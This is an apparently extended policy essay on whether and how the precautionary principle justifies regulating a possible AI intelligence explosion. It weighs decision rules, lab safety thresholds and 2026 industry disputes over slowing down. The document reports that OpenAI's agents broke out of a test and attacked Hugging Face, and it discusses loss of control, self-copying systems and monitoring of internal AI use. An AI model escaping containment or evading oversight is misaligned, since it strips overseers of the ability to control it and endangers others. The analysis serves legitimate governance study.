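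The usual reply is that hardly anyone defends that rule. Most versions apply only to severe harms, so a trivial side effect of regulation doesn't count against it. Defenders also say that the harms of acting and of not acting have seldom been equal. A needless restriction on asbestos would have wasted money, whereas the lack of one killed people. The first point works for AI, but the second is weaker, because people also die when medical advances are delayed.

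Sunstein also objects to weak versions, which he thinks are trivial because everyone already agrees that action doesn't have to wait for absolute proof. But opponents of regulation have often pointed to the lack of proof, which suggests that not everyone agrees. When California debated an AI safety bill in 2024, for example, the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill's concerns as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality", as Druzin and colleagues report. A rule like Rio's would have forced the debate onto the bill's costs and the seriousness of the threat, though it wouldn't have settled whether the bill was a good one.

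### Peterson's theorems

Peterson (2006) makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He lists conditions that any reasonable decision rule should satisfy and proves that no version of the principle can satisfy them all when a decision may lead to fatal outcomes.

A rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe can give up a large benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Suppose one research programme would cure cancer and has a 1.1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, while another would achieve nothing and has a 1 in a billion chance. The rule chooses the second, although most people think that a large enough benefit can outweigh so small a difference in risk.

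The obvious way to fix the principle is to exempt small risks. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* examines two kinds of exception and proves that each violates a different condition for choosing well between risky policies. An exception for small *increases* in risk could go wrong in AI. If each new model adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the exception allows every one of them, but 500 models add five points.

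Boyer-Kassem disputed Peterson's argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem hadn't questioned the logic of the proof. This is a limited defence, because a valid proof shows that the principle and the conditions can't all be right but leaves open which of them to give up. Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

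Another reply challenges Peterson's assumption that people can list every possible outcome, rank them all and estimate at least which are more likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management, and that precaution is meant for cases where they don't hold. This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Nobody can list every outcome of an intelligence explosion, but people do know something about relative likelihoods, for instance that releasing an untested system is more dangerous than releasing the same system after testing it. A sensible rule has to use such knowledge without treating it as more precise than it is.

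### Precautions that pass their own test

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a way to build a version that avoids paralysis. He begins with a general rule much like Rio's, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy must then be in proportion to one another, which Steel defines as consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

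In the case of AI, the damage condition could be global catastrophe, and any path to it that someone can describe could satisfy the knowledge condition. The proposed remedy is a permanent ban on automated AI research. The ban fails because someone can also describe a path from it to a catastrophe. For example, a state might secretly ignore the ban, gain a decisive military lead and start a war.

Steel tightens the knowledge condition only as far as consistency requires. Suppose each step on the path must now fit the available evidence. If the dangers of automated research meet this standard and the dangers of the ban don't, the ban passes. If both meet it, the ban fails again, and its supporters need a remedy with less dangerous side effects. A duty to test AI systems before they take over research would probably pass, because it is hard to find a realistic path from such a test to a global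 catastrophe. If the test would also make people as safe as the ban would, efficiency favours the test.

This is a convincing answer to Sunstein's paralysis objection, but it doesn't end the disagreement. People who fear a foreign rival more than they fear their own laboratories will disagree with others about which paths are realistic, and consistency doesn't settle whose judgement is better. It does require both sides to apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of AI and the dangers of restricting it.

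### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

Opponents of AI regulation often rely on Sunstein, but Druzin and colleagues point out that he accepts precaution for potentially catastrophic risks to which people can't assign probabilities. Under his *Anti-Catastrophe Principle*, regulators should allow a large margin of safety, require less evidence that the harm is probable, and choose the cheapest means of achieving their aim.

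Choosing the cheapest means is a matter of *cost-effectiveness*, which differs from comparing costs with benefits. Suppose two security systems would protect a model from thieves equally well, one for $10 million and the other for $50 million. The first is more cost-effective. Working out whether the protection is worth $10 million would require the probability of a theft and the damage it would cause. Cost-effectiveness can therefore guide a decision when those numbers are missing.

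A precautionary principle alone sets no upper limit on spending. Even the cheapest way to remove almost all the risk from AI might cost a tenth of the world's output. Someone has to decide how much safety to aim for, and that choice depends on what people would lose by aiming higher.

### A separate rule for ruin

Taleb and colleagues restrict their version to *ruin*, meaning total failure from which a system can't recover. They argue that small risks of ruin, each seemingly reasonable, accumulate until the harm is inevitable. If an activity carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin each time, the total chance is about 10 per cent after ten repetitions, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. A gambler who can lose everything therefore has to consider the whole series of bets, even if each bet looks good.

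Laboratories train and release new AI models every few months, so a regulator who judged each model separately could approve a series that was unacceptable as a whole. The total risk depends on whether the risk from each model stays the same. If people learned from each model and halved the risk every time, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, the total would never reach 2 per cent. A limit on the total risk would make sense in either case, and it wouldn't have to be a ban.

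Writing about genetically modified organisms, Taleb and colleagues demand something close to a ban. They reject cost-benefit analysis for ruin problems because the harm may be infinite, and they want scientific near-certainty of safety before anyone goes ahead. No AI developer could meet this standard, since nobody yet knows how to verify that a highly capable system will remain under control. The standard is harder to defend because a world without more capable AI still faces repeated risks of ruin, such as nuclear war, which AI might lower or raise. If both options carry some chance of ruin, a rule that treats ruin as infinitely bad gives no basis for choosing between them.

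### Planning for the worst case

The decision rule that people most often associate with precaution is *maximin*, which chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It doesn't need probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts the estimates of them.

Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option gives 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, and another gives 15 and 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. This holds even if good conditions are 99 per cent likely, in which case the second option is worth 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99.

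The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls, the theorist of justice:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. An intelligence explosion is much harder to classify.

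The first condition, that reliable probabilities are unavailable, is largely met. METR's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the extreme events that might follow an acceleration. People have rough knowledge of some steps, such as AI's growing share of research work, but not enough to calculate a reliable overall probability.

Greg Bognar argues that people who don't know how likely the outcomes are could treat them all as equally likely and then maximise expected utility, which would make Gardiner's rule redundant. For AI, the result would depend on how someone listed the outcomes. If the list is "explosion" and "no explosion", the chance of an explosion is 50 per cent. Splitting the first into "software explosion" and "hardware explosion" raises it to 67 per cent without any new evidence.

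*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes: a dislike of unknown probabilities, and the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. It argues that the second is the better foundation for precaution. If the chance of catastrophe were known to be exactly 4 per cent, the first reason would no longer apply, but most people who favour caution would still favour it, and rightly, because knowing the probability of a catastrophe doesn't make it less bad.

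The hardest condition to meet is that little would be lost by forgoing the gains from AI. About 60 million people die every year. If faster AI progress would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would result in about six million additional deaths. Economic growth also matters a great deal to poor people. Jones's calculations suggested that even quite risk-averse people might accept a large risk from AI if it halved death rates, which suggests that many people do care about the gains.

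In climate policy, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon compares two bad outcomes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people take precautions that prove unnecessary and waste money that could have done good elsewhere. In "Methane Nightmare", they take none and the Earth becomes barely habitable. Her argument for precaution relies on the first outcome being much milder than the second. An unnecessary delay to AI might also be milder than extinction, but it could mean millions of avoidable deaths, so it is a more serious mistake than wasting money.

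The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests a different reading of the condition. Some outcomes may be so bad that no gain can make up for them, so people can care about the gains and still refuse to risk those outcomes to get them. This is plausible for human extinction but less so for a moderately harmful acceleration, and it doesn't justify assuming that all delay does little harm.

Short delays and restrictions on a few dangerous experiments come close to meeting the condition, but a permanent ban clearly doesn't. An extra month of testing delays any benefits by a month, and people can keep using existing AI in the meantime, whereas a permanent ban could give up the benefits forever.

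Maximin requires that the worst outcome be unacceptable and that the cautious option guarantee something better. Extinction and a permanent loss of human control would be unacceptable to almost everyone. But a single laboratory or country can't guarantee something better by stopping, because if a rival carries on, the worst outcome may be the same as before.

Plain maximin then gives strange advice. Let a catastrophe count as −100 and a safety measure cost 5:

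| | The measure prevents a catastrophe | There was no danger | The catastrophe happens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | −5 | −5 | −105 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The worst result is −105 if we take the measure and −100 if we do nothing. Under maximin, we should therefore do nothing, even though the measure makes the worst result only 5 points worse and might save everyone.

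A related rule, *minimax regret*, handles this case better. It compares each option with the best choice in each column. Taking the measure is never more than 5 worse, while doing nothing can be 95 worse, so the rule favours the measure and would do so until its cost reached 50. It also counts the benefits that caution gives up, which maximin largely ignores. However, it would recommend a measure costing 49 even with a one in a million chance of working, so it needs a realism condition as much as maximin does.

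*A realistic threat.* The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by how well it fits with other knowledge, how much it explains and whether it has precedents. Losing control of some AI systems is realistic by this standard, and it has a precedent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The path from there to permanent, worldwide loss of control includes unprecedented steps that the superforecasters doubted. But the path is coherent and serious researchers defend it, which is enough to make the threat plausible, though not necessarily likely. Literally infinite growth of intelligence doesn't meet this standard.

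Gardiner's rule therefore supports precautions that require giving up little and would work even if others didn't cooperate. It supports a long worldwide halt much less strongly, because a halt would require giving up a lot and would guarantee safety only if every capable developer complied.

### The dispute over AI

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made the standard case against precaution in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that acting on speculative fears about AI would limit innovation, economic growth and social progress. They propose an *innovation principle* instead, on the assumption that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. Governments would encourage new technology and deal with specific problems if they occurred.

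This is good advice for most software. A faulty photo filter harms few people, and its developer can fix it the next day. But the approach depends on people being able to correct mistakes after they see them, and people worry that an intelligence explosion could cause harms they couldn't correct. A rule based on the vast majority of innovations gives no guidance about rare exceptions.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whose argument Druzin and colleagues discuss, gives more weight to the harm delay could do. He argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens humanity's existence, and he would postpone regulation until regulators know more. The benefits of existing AI are fairly certain, but the cures and growth that people expect from an intelligence explosion are as speculative as the disasters, since both depend on the same acceleration.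 Anyone who discounts the disasters because the acceleration may never come has to discount those benefits too.

Waiting for more knowledge is sensible if the knowledge will arrive before the danger and waiting won't make the danger harder to control. Neither condition is certain for recursive self-improvement. In climate negotiations in the early 1990s, Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when he rejected advice to wait on behalf of small island states.

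These arguments have since become political positions. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of American attitudes, describes a spectrum of views from strict precaution to as little regulation as possible. In early 2025, the Trump administration revoked earlier AI policies that it regarded as barriers to American innovation.

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They cite the right to life in human rights law and the spread of the precautionary principle from environmental treaties to public health. The European Union's courts, for example, have treated precaution as a general principle that also covers health and consumer safety.

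The law is less settled than their conclusion suggests. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. A weaker reading, in which the principle *permits* states to restrict a technology before they have proof, has better support. That could still matter a great deal, for instance if a company or trading partner challenged an AI safety law as an unjustified trade barrier.

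Druzin and colleagues also want governments to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential harms. Full understanding is too high a standard for any complex technology. The rule would also come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can use a model to build the next one without ever selling it. A precaution against that danger has to cover development inside the laboratory.

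The precautionary principle can even call for protecting AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) applies it to the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own, and argues for giving them a limited form of legal agency. Someone worried about losing control might see legal standing as an added danger, since it could make a system harder to switch off. Both concerns are precautionary, so the principle alone can't settle which should come first. The paper usefully limits its version to cases where doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures, so supporters of legal agency have to examine its risks too.

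### Acting in proportion to the evidence

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his rule captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better. Navigation is a helpful comparison for AI because it offers options between full speed and staying in port. A captain in fog can slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn.

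The economist Alan Randall states this idea in general form. Evidence stronger than some level $E$, of a threat more serious than some level $T$, calls for a remedy more potent than some level $R$. The levels depend on one another, so weak evidence of a grave threat may justify a mild remedy, but a drastic remedy needs stronger evidence. Randall also lowers the standard of evidence for remedies that are likely to produce more evidence. This matters especially for AI research, where the strength of the feedback is unknown partly because laboratories haven't run or published the experiments that would measure it. A duty to report the results of such experiments needs much less justification than a halt, because it imposes little burden and would help to show whether a halt was necessary.

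Precautions can also be provisional. World Trade Organization rules on food safety let a country adopt a measure based on the available information when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Toxicologists similarly take a dose that appears safe for animals and usually divide it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. The factor allows for what they don't know, and better data can replace it. In AI, a regulator could set a limit well below the level of automation that looks dangerous, then raise or lower it as laboratories learn more.

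On the present evidence, a defensible version of the principle would let governments act without proof that an intelligence explosion is coming. They could require information and testing now, and impose stronger measures if the feedback turned out to be strengthening. They could ban a particular experiment if its failure would be irreversible and the ban didn't create an equally serious danger. They would also have to relax these measures if the evidence showed that the feedback was fading, because restrictions that no longer protected anyone would still harm patients and poor people.

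## Preparing before the evidence is settled

A government can respond to a possible intelligence explosion through *prevention*, which makes the explosion less likely or slower, or through *preparation*, which limits the damage without changing its probability. Stockpiling vaccines, for example, would not stop AI research, but the vaccines would help even if the explosion began in another country.

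The value of prevention depends on how much it changes the probability. Preparation has a different test. With $p$ for the probability of an explosion, $L_0$ and $L_1$ for the damage without and with the preparation, and $C$ for its cost, it is worthwhile if

$$p\,(L_0 - L_1) > C.$$

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 4 per cent chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage, and an emergency plan would cut the damage to $9.9 trillion. The plan is worth up to $4 billion. Its supporters can justify it without showing that anyone could stop an explosion, which is the hardest thing to show. The probability still matters, because at 0.4 per cent the same plan is worth only up to $400 million.

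### Four measures and three outcomes

The table compares four measures that people often discuss together. Under the first, laboratories tell a regulator how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve. The third is a legal power that a government could use later, while the fourth stops development now.

| Measure | Explosion | Steady progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on research automation | Early warning, if someone has the power to act on it | Better estimates of the feedback, for some staff time | Evidence that stronger rules can go |
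| Emergency plans | Faster response to attacks, job losses or loss of control | Useful in smaller crises | Partly wasted, though existing AI can still cause crises |
| Power to slow development | Time to fix problems, if rivals slow down too | Little benefit unless a specific danger appears; risk of abuse | No proper use; the risk of abuse remains |
| Immediate halt | Could prevent it, if every capable developer complied | Delays cures and growth | Achieves almost nothing, but gives up little |

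Reporting and emergency plans would waste little money if AI progress levelled off. Hospitals and power companies need plans for cyberattacks anyway, and if reports showed that the feedback had faded, a government would have grounds to relax its other rules. A power to slow development also costs little money, but a government could lose a lot of political support over it.

A halt would sacrifice the most if AI would otherwise have improved steadily, because each year of the halt would delay a year's worth of better medicine and other benefits. If AI would have stalled completely anyway, a halt would give up few improvements. The case against a halt is therefore weaker for people who expect AI to stall soon than for those who expect it to keep improving.

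### The value of keeping choices open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can build on wild land now or later, but can't restore it afterwards. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, now usually called *option value*, though Arrow and Fisher's version is strictly "quasi-option value".

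Suppose a laboratory could let AI run its research with no human review, and could never go back, perhaps because its staff would leave or lose their skills. There is a 95 per cent chance that this is safe and brings a benefit of 10, and a 5 per cent chance that it does harm of 100. Going ahead now has an expected value of

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5.$$

That is better than never making the change, which is worth zero. But suppose a year of tests would reveal whether the change was safe, and the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 9. The laboratory would go ahead only after a good result, so waiting is worth $0.95 \times 9$, or 8.55, almost twice as much as going ahead immediately.

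If the year's tests gave no information, the laboratory would face the same risk for a smaller benefit, with an expected value of 3.55, and should have gone ahead at once. The option value, which is the value of the information, is therefore 5. If the tests never raise a false alarm, they only have to catch about a fifth of the dangerous cases to make waiting the better choice.

The argument fails if the laboratory can easily reverse the decision. If it could restore human review at the first sign of trouble and limit the harm to 2, going ahead now would be worth 9.4. The argument also fails if waiting produces no information. People learn a lot about AI by building and testing it, so if a halt also stopped the experiments, they would learn little about the danger while they waited.

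### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Acting too late or too early can have permanent effects. If a government acts too late, people may already have downloaded a dangerous model, and nobody can recall every copy. A group that has escaped all checks on its power won't hand that power back. If a government acts too early, patients may die waiting for a cure, and a country whose researchers have moved abroad may never regain its lead.

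Regulation is harder to undo in practice than on paper. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Britain still has it. A new agency's staff have reason to defend its work, and so do large companies that can afford to comply when smaller rivals can't. The people harmed by a delay seldom know it, because nobody can identify the medicine that would have saved them. A government could also use emergency powers over AI to control the best systems, then use those systems to resist anyone who tried to take the powers away.

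Still, the worst results of acting late are harder to reverse than an unnecessary reporting rule or an extra month of testing. This justifies early steps that are easy to undo, but gives much less support to a permanent ban or a broad power with no end date. A power could expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it. Legislatures do renew temporary measures, as Parliament did with Peel's tax, so the law should also require the government to publish its evidence that the danger remains.

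### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues propose that governments prioritise seeing what is happening inside AI companies, being able to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

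*Visibility* comes first because companies use new systems internally before they release them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover the share of research contributions made by AI, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, incidents involving internal systems, and how companies decide to give those systems more work. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI workers. These spending figures would help explain why estimates of the feedback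 differ so much.

Governments could go further and require outsiders to test a system before a company uses it internally, or place auditors inside the company, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors at power plants. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a step in this direction, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Inspectors would have plenty to examine, since Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most caused no known harm.

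Companies can fairly object that detailed reports would help their rivals go faster. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but the public would then have to trust the regulator, much as it now has to trust METR.

For *steering*, Chan and colleagues list several ways to control the pace:

- Companies could have to meet conditions before expanding automated research, such as reliable monitoring, or stay within a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period.
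- Data centre operators and governments could prepare to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else.
- Some systems could run only on networks with no outside connection, so that they couldn't copy themselves elsewhere or attack other computers.
- Researchers could develop ways to check that companies and countries were keeping to an agreement.

Governments could also steer the direction of progress. They could use prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing time to support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases, and promise in advance to buy such treatments. To lower the risk of war, they could share information about incidents, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear how they would respond if a rival expanded its automated research.

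Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one. A capability limit makes this easy, because whoever chooses the benchmark can pick one on which the favoured company's models score low enough to stay under the limit. Publishing the criteria before anyone knows who will exceed them would help, as would letting companies appeal to a court. Chan and colleagues also leave open the numbers that are hardest to set, including how much capabilities should be allowed to rise and how long a pause should last.

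*Adaptation* covers what to do if an explosion comes anyway. Governments could use AI to speed up their own decisions, write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and fund medical defences against engineered viruses. To preserve checks on power, they could require government AI systems to follow the law, publish the rules that govern those systems' behaviour, and give citizens AI good enough to detect official abuses. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of an explosion won't have them in time. Most would still be useful if AI progress plateaued, since governments can already abuse existing AI.

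### Anthropic's threshold

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if a measurement passes a set threshold. Rivals may agree to such a rule more easily while nobody knows whom it will affect. Whether the rule works then depends on how precisely it defines the threshold, who measures it and what must happen next.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic doesn't think it is close to that.

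The second is a "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to automated research. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a pace double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the *rate* of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year brings two normal years of progress, which is $9 \times 9$, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. If each doubling is worth 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the yearly gain rises from about 14 points to about 29.

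METR's findings don't settle whether Anthropic has *observed* such a doubling. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration is too uncertain, and its baseline may be too slow, since the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. The requirement about causes is easier to meet, because METR credits AI with most of the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the November assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

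The word "expect" makes the threshold much easier to meet. If the pace has already risen 1.9-fold and AI's contribution is growing, a twofold rise is a modest prediction. Anthropic relied on such expectations when it declared the threshold met in its stock market filing of 10 November. Zinner points out that this doesn't contradict the document Anthropic issued a day earlier for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that that model did not meet the threshold.

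Counting expected progress is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had already once recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report.

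### What happens when a company reaches the line

None of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold requires it to slow down. It plans ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep a complete log of its critical development work and use AI to search the log for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Its plans also include systematic tests of its models for harmful tendencies, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one planned measure, an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards against biological weapons, has been complete since 6 October. Anthropic compared this system with the efforts of outside testers to whom it pays rewards.

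Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current policy commits the company to less, and separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong case that neither state-backed thieves nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations unless it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

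Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. That could well happen, but every company can make the same argument. If each of five laboratories will slow down only when the other four do, all five can sincerely support a slowdown and still not slow down. Conditional promises work only if the laboratories can check on one another, so the verification tools that Chan and colleagues propose would make Anthropic's conditional promise more useful.

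A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research as a change since the previous report. Some revision is reasonable, because nobody could have defined the threshold well in 2023. But a company under commercial pressure shouldn't be the only judge of when its own threshold applies. Outside review has made some difference. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence.

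The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets different thresholds for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if an AI agent is better than human research scientists, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

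METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings can't show whether OpenAI has reached either level. A doubled pace would be well short of a fivefold one. If a fivefold pace had to last six months before anyone declared it "Critical", those six months would already have brought two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's agent criterion could give an earlier warning, but only if the company could recognise such an agent promptly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its rules, so these thresholds may change.

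### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, and was worried about misuse, serious economic disruption and losing control of AI. According to ETV Bharat, he thought recent advances came mainly from AI's growing ability to build its successors. He expected progress to seem fast even after a slowdown, so he wasn't asking for a halt.

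Amodei also called for laboratories to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported this, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call to slow down. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's first stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

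Anthropic's spending commitments also make slowing down harder. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company could use that computing capacity to serve customers instead of doing research, so the contracts don't rule out a slower pace. But its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and customers have so far paid more because the models keep improving.

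President Trump opposes a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had ruled out "putting on brakes". Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) that he sees no need for restraints other than the president. Even on that view, he should want companies to report on their research, because no president can respond well to an acceleration that only the companies know about.

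Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his example, a model that Meta held back over safety and security. The example shows that a company can delay a product by itself, but it doesn't address the worry about self-improvement, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagreed with Amodei. Nvidia could lose chip sales if the laboratories slowed down, though that doesn't make him wrong.

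On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both sign because the accord deals with how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

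The two sides are closest on auditors and embedded evaluators. These are also a good choice for anyone unsure whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because they cost little, a company can end the arrangement later, and they could supply the evidence for deciding whether to slow down. How much they help will depend on what they are allowed to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.
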